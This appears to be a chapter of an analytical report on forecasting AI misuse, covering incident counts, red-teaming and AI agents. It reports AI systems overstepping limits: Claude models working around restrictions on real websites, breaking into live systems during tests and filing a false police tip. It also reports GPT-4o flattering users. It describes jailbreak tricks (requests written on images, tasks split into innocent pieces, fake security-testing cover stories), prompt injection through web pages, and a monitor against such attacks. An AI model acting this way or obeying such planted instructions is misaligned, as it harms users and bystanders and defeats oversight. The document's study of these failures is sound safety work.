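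Totals are no easier to interpret. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). As Mengesha and colleagues explain, such counts mix three quantities:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot, and the harm rate is the share of those opportunities that end in harm.

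Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the number of recorded incidents, harmful conversations and total conversations in cases where Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, though some of the 2025 entries were safety tests or general warnings. The estimated number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. Judged by the incident count alone, chatbots would have seemed to be getting more dangerous. The estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, but they are far higher than anything in the database. Some 2025 entries cover many cases, and counting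 each case gives a total of between about 10,000 and 110,000 for the year, which is still less than 3% of the estimated 4 million.

Deliberate harm is even harder to measure, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine whether harm per attempt was rising for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

This bias can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose journalists report one in 100 voice-cloning frauds against companies, but only one in 10,000 cases of a man using AI to monitor his partner (both figures are invented). If a database holds 20 of each, the true numbers are 2,000 frauds and 200,000 cases of monitoring. A developer who listed partner abuse as the main danger would be right, but the database would show the two as equally common. The same bias may explain why slow social and economic harms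 make up 18% of researchers' list but only 4% of recorded incidents.

For common or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, along with data from the companies that run the systems. A survey could ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had made a fake nude image of them, and so include people who never told the police or a journalist.

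## What does red-teaming before release find and miss?

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a product cause harm before others do. It began in military exercises where some officers played the enemy, and security specialists later used it on computer networks. A developer can list fraud as a risk without testing anything, but a red team has to get the product to help with a fraud, so its findings are better evidence than a list. But the result is usually a harmful answer on a test machine, and someone still has to forecast who would want that answer and what they would do with it.

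### From choosing harms to deciding on release

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team works. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its testers choose a serious harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it, instead of trying every attack they know. They narrow the choice by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, testers can skip hiding malicious instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, if the model is too small to read it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model helping with short stories.

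Next, the team decides whom the testers will play. Some play attackers, such as scammers, and others play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think an accidental failure is probably worse than the same failure provoked on purpose, and they say most safety research neglects the accidental cases.

Red-teaming methods can be simple. One model that reads images usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote it on a picture. In another operation, testers assured a language model that no user would be harmed, described some persuasion techniques to it, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Simple tricks like these often work as well as attacks that require heavy computation and full access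 to the model, and real attackers mostly use the simple ones.

Rating severity is harder, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If a failure occurs in a share p of attempts, the chance that n attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty attempts have about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. A thousand attempts still have a 5% chance of missing one that occurs 0.3% of the time. In a hypothetical product with a million conversations a day, that failure would occur 3,000 times daily. The formula assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but red teams look for the worst case, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often customers will encounter the problem.

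Microsoft's red team looks for weaknesses, and the product's developers repair them. The team then attacks again, since a repair can create a new weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect this cycle to produce a system that costs more to attack than the attacker stands to gain, not a perfectly safe one. Managers have to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

### Experts, the public and automated tools

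Microsoft calls in outside specialists when neither its testers nor a language model can judge an answer, for example about medicine or chemical weapons. Specialists know what a dangerous answer looks like, but they may not know how people will use the product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. One interviewee worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped to develop. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or annoying when a chatbot sent them.

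Members of the public bring a wider range of backgrounds to red-teaming. In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to provoke harmful answers from eight companies' models. Each session lasted 50 minutes, so the exercise could find harmful answers but not users' attachment to a chatbot, which takes longer to develop.

Automated tools can make far more attempts than people can. PyRIT, which Microsoft developed and published, rewrites a request in many forms, sends each version to the product and has another model score the replies. This helps the team estimate how often a known failure occurs. PyRIT is much less useful for discovering harms nobody has thought of, because someone has to tell the program what to look for. Eleven testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which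 they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work.

### Pressure to find less

Most people in the same study said that red-teaming started only after developers had built the product, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then a serious finding means delay and expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defending team win. Another tester's team broke into an AI weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. The managers had enjoyed the team's earlier work, a set of fake disaster reports, and had thought of using it for publicity, but they were furious about the break-in and ordered the attacks to stop.

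Organisations also influence what red-teaming finds by choosing which harms to test for. A tester at a social media company checked automatically generated comments against a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the list. An expert who tested a government chatbot received 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in the industry, because regulators would notice only the worst offender and the safest company would lose customers. Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were protecting and got vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers".

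The interviews show why a report with no serious findings is ambiguous. The product may be safe, or the testers may have had the wrong list of things to test, too little time, or a manager who wanted favorable results. But seventeen interviews in one country cannot show how common these pressures are. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and some recruited others they knew.

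Ren and colleagues recommend starting earlier and studying both vulnerable and malicious users. One company in the study already recruits aggressive users to attack its products. For a tracker or a camera, the equivalent would be consulting people who work with abuse victims, which Apple reportedly failed to do before releasing the AirTag.

### GPT-4 and its outside experts

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to attack it. They worked in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI published the results in the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and how the company tested for them. It acknowledged that the group leaned towards people from Western, English-speaking countries.

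The experts and OpenAI's own staff flagged convincing false statements, phishing emails, propaganda and help with dangerous chemistry. One expert connected GPT-4 to chemical databases and suppliers and used it to find alternatives to a known compound that were available for anyone to buy. Another group tested the model and found that it could not effectively copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The GPT-4 System Card also warned of overreliance, in which people stop checking a model's answers as it becomes more accurate.

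The card's warning about false statements proved right. Courts in several countries have since caught lawyers citing cases that chatbots had invented, though this is overreliance on a malfunction rather than misuse. Criminals and propagandists also began using language models, as the card expected. OpenAI had cautioned that users could still get around the model's refusals, and nearly two years later Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that this still took little effort for most models.

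The GPT-4 system card was weaker on emotional dependence. It listed encouragement of self-harm among the things the model should not produce, but its example tests showed only single requests and answers. The cases that later reached the courts involved long relationships with chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT.

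None of the figures in the GPT-4 system card predicts how much harm would occur. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests. That figure measures how well a safeguard worked on a fixed set of test prompts, not how many people would make such requests or keep rewording them.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. This harm arose in ordinary use, without anyone turning ChatGPT against another person, so a search for misuse would not have found it.

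OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update was reviewed before launch. The update did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

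OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The programmer and commentator Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the human testers. That is fair, but the A/B test had a more basic problem, because people tend to like flattery and a flattering model would therefore have scored higher on the test meant to detect the fault. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

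In hindsight, the testers' unease looks more informative than it may have been. Their description, "slightly off", did not name a harm or a victim. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about nearly every update, those doubts were a poor reason to stop this one. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The new test should catch sycophancy if it returns, but it is harder to predict whether the company will act on the next vague complaint.

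### AI toys

Some products go on sale with faults that outsiders can find quickly. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys that contain chatbots. One could not hold an internet connection, so the researchers tested the other three for inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls.

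The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o by default. It explained how to light a match and discussed sex in detail in conversations longer than ten minutes (Combs, 2025). Two of the three toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, and one surprised them by joining a nearby conversation.

These faults are closer to malfunction than to misuse, since a child who asks a toy bear about matches is not trying to hurt anyone. Murray and colleagues did warn about one kind of misuse, which is that criminals could use recordings of a child's voice to fake a kidnapping. They did not say how many cases to expect or by when, so their forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong.

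OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it let toy companies build products on them for much younger children. It told PIRG that its rules require those companies to keep minors safe, and that it offers tools to detect harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether the toy makers had to use the tools. This arrangement leaves a gap in testing, because OpenAI can test its model thoroughly for adults without testing the toy bear that uses it, while a small toy company may assume that OpenAI has already done the testing.

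FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma, carried out a safety audit and changed the toy. A year later PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A plastic bunny from Alilo, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a rigorous review. A stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A robotic pet took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

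Shops and governments mostly reacted to AI toys after they were on sale. Mortimer (2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*) counted at least 28 AI toys for sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). But on 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. California will pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 (Belsky, 2026, *When a toy becomes a friend*).

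PIRG's testers were adults asking leading questions, and the toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The tests therefore show what the toys can do, but nobody has counted how many children have had such conversations.

### Scoring the three cases

None of the testers gave a number of victims or a date, so scale and timing cannot be scored.

| Element | GPT-4 experts (2023) | GPT-4o testers (2025) | PIRG's toy tests (2025) |
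|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | False statements, phishing and propaganda: hit. Emotional dependence: mostly a miss | "Slightly off": too vague to score | Explicit talk and dangerous advice: possible, frequency unknown |
| Who does it to whom | Criminals and propagandists against the public: hit | Not specified | Toys to young children: no count of cases |
| Safeguards | Users can get round refusals: hit | Not specified | Filters fail: still true of Alilo's bunny in 2026, no longer true of Kumma |

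### Relationships, bystanders and updates

Before release, testers can judge whether an answer is acceptable, but they can't observe how a user's friendship with the device develops over six months. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of using it, such as changes in people's behaviour. Most standard tests of generative AI cover only the outputs. The paper proposes using red-teaming to find failures, and field tests, in which people use the product in their normal surroundings, to learn how far those failures extend.

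Field tests would help only if they measured the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small field test, and its result was misleading because it recorded what users liked. A test of an AI toy would have to last for weeks and track the child's behavior as well as the toy's, for example by asking parents whether the child had become upset when the toy was switched off. It would also expose children to a product that might be unsafe.

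Most tests leave out bystanders because bystanders don't type prompts. Engineers can measure the brightness of the recording light on a pair of glasses, but to find out whether strangers notice it, they have to film strangers who don't know about the test, which raises the same consent problem as the product itself. Makers can get part of the answer from volunteers who believe the study is about something else, as researchers did with AirTag alerts.

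Software updates can also make a test out of date, because a red team's report describes only the version available at the time, and a camera or toy may stay in a home for years. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each of which could change behaviour that earlier testers had approved. Owners of the Kumma bear could switch to a different model through a web page, so two children with identical bears might be talking to different chatbots.

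### Evidence that red-teaming prevented harm

Red teams can object that comparisons like these count only their failures, since a fault that developers repair before release causes no incident. The lack of incidents cannot prove that the repair was needed, as with other self-defeating forecasts, but companies could publish evidence that would help show whether it was.

The most useful record would be a dated list of every fault the testers found, with how likely they thought it was to cause harm and whether the developers repaired it. Suppose testers find 40 faults in a product and the developers repair 30. A year later, nine of the ten unrepaired faults have caused incidents, compared with one of the 30 repaired ones, and two other incidents involve faults the testers missed. The repairs probably prevented a lot of harm. However, comparing the two groups would overstate the benefit if the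 developers repaired only the easy faults and those were also the least likely to cause harm, and would understate it if they repaired the most dangerous faults first.

Records of blocked attempts would help too, as they do with other safeguards. Companies have reasons to keep such information private, since it can embarrass them and help attackers find faults that remain. Publishing it a year late would reduce the risk of helping attackers. The system cards that companies issue for new models and AI agents would be a natural place for it, because companies could use each card to report what happened to the previous card's findings.

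PIRG's two rounds of toy tests are a small version of this comparison. Kumma failed, its maker FoloToy changed it, and it passed a year later, while Alilo's bunny failed both times. This is fairly good evidence that FoloToy's changes work against the kinds of questions PIRG asks. But we can't tell how many children the changes protected, because nobody knows how many would have asked those questions.

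## How have forecasts about AI agents held up?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step instruction. OpenAI, which released its first browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025, listed the dangers it expected from its agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published forecasts of how criminals and spies would use AI. Both were mostly right about the kinds of harm, but neither predicted how many victims there would be. Within months of the NCSC's second forecast, agents were carrying out more of some attacks than its wording suggested.

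### What an agent adds for an attacker

A fraudster using a chatbot has to carry out each step it explains, describe the result and ask what to do next. An agent can take the step, read the result and choose the next one itself. It can also use any accounts and software its user connects to it, so an agent logged into a mailbox can read and send email as the owner.

Agents also reduce the time criminals lose on failed attacks, so they can make it practical to attempt break-ins on many more targets, as AI-written messages did for personalised fraud. Suppose a skilled criminal needs 20 hours to attack a small company and succeeds once in 50 attempts, so each success takes 1,000 hours of work. If an agent succeeds no more often but needs only ten minutes of the criminal's time per target, each success takes a little over eight hours of that time. These figures are invented, but they show how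 an agent can increase the number of victims without being better at hacking than its user.

### How a web page can redirect an agent

An agent uses the same model to process its owner's request and the web pages it visits. The model has to distinguish instructions from text that is only meant to be read, and it sometimes gets this wrong. Anyone who can put text on a page or in an email can therefore try to give instructions to the agents that read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

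For example, a woman asks her agent to compare hotel prices, and one listing contains instructions for agents to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. If her agent obeys, the attacker has got her emails without stealing her password, owning an agent or knowing who she is. The target here is the product's buyer, who in AirTag cases was usually the offender.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) grouped the dangers into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. OpenAI used the same three groups in July for a more powerful product, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

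| Danger | Tests of Operator | Tests of ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refused 97% of requests for illicit activity | Refused 97% of banned financial tasks such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes ones such as bank transfers |
| Mistakes | 13 errors in 100 typical tasks, before safeguards | Asked the user to confirm 91% of the actions that needed it |
| Hostile instructions | Fell for 23% of 31 test attacks, against 62% before safeguards | Resisted 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and leak it |

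As with GPT-4, OpenAI did not use these test results to forecast harm, though it could have done so for mistakes. Of the 13 errors, five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm actions cut the risk by about 90%, which would leave about 1.3 errors per 100 tasks. At a hypothetical million tasks a day, that is about 13,000 errors. The same calculation doesn't work for hostile instructions, because their number depends on how many people decide to write them.

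OpenAI also built a monitor that pauses Operator when it suspects an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. After testers discovered new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, but until then it had been missing a fifth of the attacks. At Operator's launch, Willison was sceptical of the monitor and expected "all kinds of novel successful prompt injection style attacks" once the public tried the product. OpenAI expected new attacks as well, and The Decoder reported that concern about them had apparently delayed the launch.

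OpenAI was less worried about hacking and rated Operator's cybersecurity risk "Low", the same rating it had given the underlying model, GPT-4o. In March 2025, when it let selected developers build on Operator's model, it added a warning about "higher-scale misuse" such as automated spam and fraud.

### What the NCSC expected

The NCSC uses words such as "unlikely" to mean specific ranges of probability, following a scale that the UK government publishes for intelligence assessments, so its forecasts are much easier to score than most of the warnings about trackers or glasses. The first two forecasts in the table come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), and the others come from its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

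| Forecast | Wording | Probability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks | "almost certainly" | 95% or more | Two years from January 2024 |
| Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | "unlikely" | 25–35% | Before 2025 |
| AI increases attacks by improving existing methods, without creating new ones | "highly likely" | 80–90% | To 2027 |
| AI tools give more groups the ability to break into systems | "highly likely" | 80–90% | To 2027 |
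| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | "realistic possibility" | 40% to just under 50% | By 2027 |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | "unlikely" | 25–35% | To 2027 |

The first forecast was the safest, because cyberattacks were already increasing. It was also hard to disprove, because the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. Any such increase would therefore count as support for the forecast, whatever its cause.

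The number of major cyber incidents in Britain is a poor measure of what AI contributed to them. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. But the agency attributed the rise to Britain's growing dependence on digital systems and to more ransomware, as reported in TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). In 2026 the rate was still about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), even though attackers were using AI more.

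The NCSC deliberately left attacks on AI tools out of its January 2024 assessment, which therefore contained no forecast about hostile instructions. In May 2025 it included them and predicted that attackers would "almost certainly" exploit AI systems connected to company data. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

The first surprise came within months, when a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes the campaign, which potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped find ways in, decided which data to take and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal's standing instructions to the agent included a cover story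 about authorised security testing.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and a small number of successful break-ins. Claude, acting as an agent, did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

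Four months earlier, the NCSC had written that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". The forecast was strictly correct, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But anyone who took it to mean that people would still do most of the work was wrong by September. The forecast would have been more useful if it had included an estimate of how much of the work people would do or how many decisions they would make.

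The deadline is vague too, since "to 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. If "unlikely" means 30%, the forecast's Brier score will be 0.09 if no such attack occurs by the deadline and 0.49 if one does. A score of 0.49 would not prove that the NCSC had judged badly, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

One part of the January 2024 assessment looks worse in hindsight. The NCSC expected AI to give the most capable states only "minimal uplift" over two years in moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The espionage group's agent moved between computers in this way within those two years. Most attackers did not use AI this way, though. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) had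 used Claude to move through a network, whereas 560 had used it for help with malicious software. The NCSC was nearly right about the typical attacker but wrong about the most advanced ones, who can do the most damage.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all abuse of Claude. The score measures how dangerous an account's activity looked, not how much harm its victims suffered.

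By September 2026 the methods of the espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state agencies to individuals. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This supports the NCSC's forecast that AI would enable more groups to break into systems, but Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical. It also has a commercial interest in being seen to catch abuse, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

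This evidence is consistent with OpenAI's low rating for Operator, because the attackers Anthropic described used a different company's model, mostly through a coding agent. In the study by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. A hacker has little reason to prefer an agent that works through a browser and keeps asking for confirmation. Anyone who judged the danger of agents from the launch documents of consumer products would have missed the coding agents that most of these attackers used.

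### OpenClaw and other personal agents

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became popular in early 2026. Owners run it on their own computers and can connect it to their email, files and messaging apps. They can also install add-ons written by strangers. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it had checked in OpenClaw's public store were malicious.

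Attackers have also used hostile instructions against OpenClaw. Anthropic lists this among the methods of opportunistic criminals in its September 2026 report, but does not say how often it works. OpenAI and Willison were therefore right about the kind of attack, but nobody has published a count of victims. The weakness persists in newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom followed hostile instructions typed directly into a chat, but followed them more often when they came through tools or outside content, which is how they would reach a working agent.

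OpenAI's launch forecasts did not cover malicious add-ons, since Operator had no store for them. The NCSC came closer to forecasting them in May 2025, when it listed attacks through suppliers among the ways to exploit AI systems. As safeguards, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT agent's memory at launch and restricted its internet access from the command line, whereas OpenClaw's owner decides how much access it gets and may not know the risks.

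### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The government's probability scale does not include "real prospect", so the warning has no defined probability. Software companies were finding and repairing far more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

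Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining automated tools built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If the rise began in September, Horne's warning came after it had started and deserves little credit as a forecast. The May 2025 assessment deserves more credit because it predicted more attacks through existing methods, and the NCSC now found that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

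Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total also includes those that did not. One break-in at a company that stores data for many clients could also produce many reports.

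According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. A month earlier, in *Cyber chief*, Britain's NCSC had forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast may already have come true, depending on whether any of these campaigns reached Britain and whether an unsuccessful attempt counts as an attack.

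| Evidence | What it shows about AI |
|---|---|
| At least 17 organisations potentially affected by extortion in a month (2025) | AI took part; Anthropic observed its own model in use |
| About thirty espionage targets, few successes (2025) | AI took part; Anthropic observed its own model in use |
| "A marked rise" in Britain since September 2026 | The NCSC attributes the attacks to people using AI, but the phrase is not a number |
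| Campaigns against critical infrastructure since at least October 2026 | The FBI attributes them to people using AI |
| 830 breach reports in Japan in 16 days | Only suggests that AI contributed |
| 204 major British incidents in a year, up from 89 | The NCSC gave other explanations |

Even where AI was clearly involved, these figures do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without it. The NCSC noted in November that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools changed the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks.

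### When the agent causes harm and nobody meant it to

Agents sometimes cause harm without a malicious user. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several Claude models had broken into real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

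In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

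This is not misuse, since nobody was using Claude to hurt the police. The NCSC's assessments did not cover such events because they dealt with hostile people. OpenAI's system cards had a category that fits them, model mistakes, and the company recognised that a mistake could harm people other than the user. But its examples were slips such as ordering the wrong food, and its main safeguard was to have the agent ask its user before acting. That safeguard depends on the agent recognising a step as risky and a person being there to answer, so it is less reliable when an agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task or runs in an automated test with nobody watching.

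OpenAI foresaw that testing an agent could cause harm, so it told Operator's outside testers to avoid tasks that might do real-world damage. Some of them built imitation websites and mailboxes to attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the results might therefore miss the worst risks. Developers have to choose between a realistic test that can harm strangers and a safe one that may not show how the agent behaves on the real internet.

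### Scoring the forecasts

The table covers misuse only, so it leaves out model mistakes.

| Element | OpenAI's agent system cards (2025) | NCSC, January 2024 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Hostile instructions: hit. Harmful requests: too broad to score | More effective intrusions by existing methods: hit | Same methods, used faster and more widely: hit. Attacks on AI systems: hit |
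| Who does it to whom | Hostile websites against users: hit, frequency unknown | Advanced uses limited to well-resourced groups: too narrow by late 2025 | More groups gain the ability to attack: hit |
| Scale | No number: cannot be scored | More attacks, no number: cannot be scored | More attacks, no number: cannot be scored |
| Timing | No date: cannot be scored | No known advanced use before 2025: hit | Fully automated attacks unlikely to 2027: still open |
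| Safeguards | Attackers will find new ways past them: hit | Not specified | Criminals will work to get around AI models' safeguards: hit |

The NCSC has a better record than most forecasters of earlier products, partly because it gave probabilities and deadlines. But several of the forecasts it got right were that existing trends would continue.

### Why agents are harder to forecast than a fixed device

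Apple has changed the AirTag's software several times, but the tag still reports a location and makes a sound. Operator changed far more in six months. In January 2025 it was a browsing agent for a limited group of users. In March OpenAI let developers use Operator's model outside the browser. In May OpenAI (2025) replaced the underlying model with one based on o3, and in July it combined Operator's abilities with a research tool and a command line in ChatGPT agent. The newer product did worse on one safety measure, resisting 67% of test attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. Those figures leave out monitors and other outside protections.

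A modest improvement in the model can also make a sudden difference to what an agent can do. If a task has n steps and the agent completes each one with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. Real agents can often try again, which raises their chances. The formula still shows why an attack that rarely works with one model can work routinely with the next, and why a forecaster who extends a slow trend may badly misjudge when attacks will start to work.

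In July 2025 ChatGPT agent could not complete a simulated attack on an online shop's network unless testers supplied part of the code. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December 2026 two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The tests differ, so the gap between the results can't be measured, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

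Giving an agent a new tool can make its existing tools more dangerous. An agent that can read private email but cannot contact anyone has no obvious way to leak it. Once the owner adds a tool that posts to websites, an attacker can send an email instructing the agent to post private messages online. The number of possible pairs of tools also grows faster than the number of tools, from 10 pairs with five tools to 190 with 20. OpenAI warned in July 2025 that hostile instructions could do more damage because ChatGPT agent had access to more tools at once. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, business customers can also build their own connections between ChatGPT and other software. OpenAI therefore cannot test every combination before launch.

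Safeguards can change as quickly as abilities. OpenAI said several of ChatGPT agent's restrictions applied "at launch" and that it might revisit them. A provider can also improve a safeguard overnight, as OpenAI did with Operator's monitor, or ban an abusive account. Neither measure stops someone who runs an open model on their own computer, one of the methods the NCSC described in November 2026.

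A forecast about an agent goes out of date faster than one about a tracker. The NCSC replaced its two-year assessment of January 2024 after less than 16 months, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends projections to 2028. OpenAI publishes a system card when it releases a major new agent, but nobody publishes one when an owner connects an existing agent to a bank account.

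## How could misuse of a new AI wearable be forecast better?

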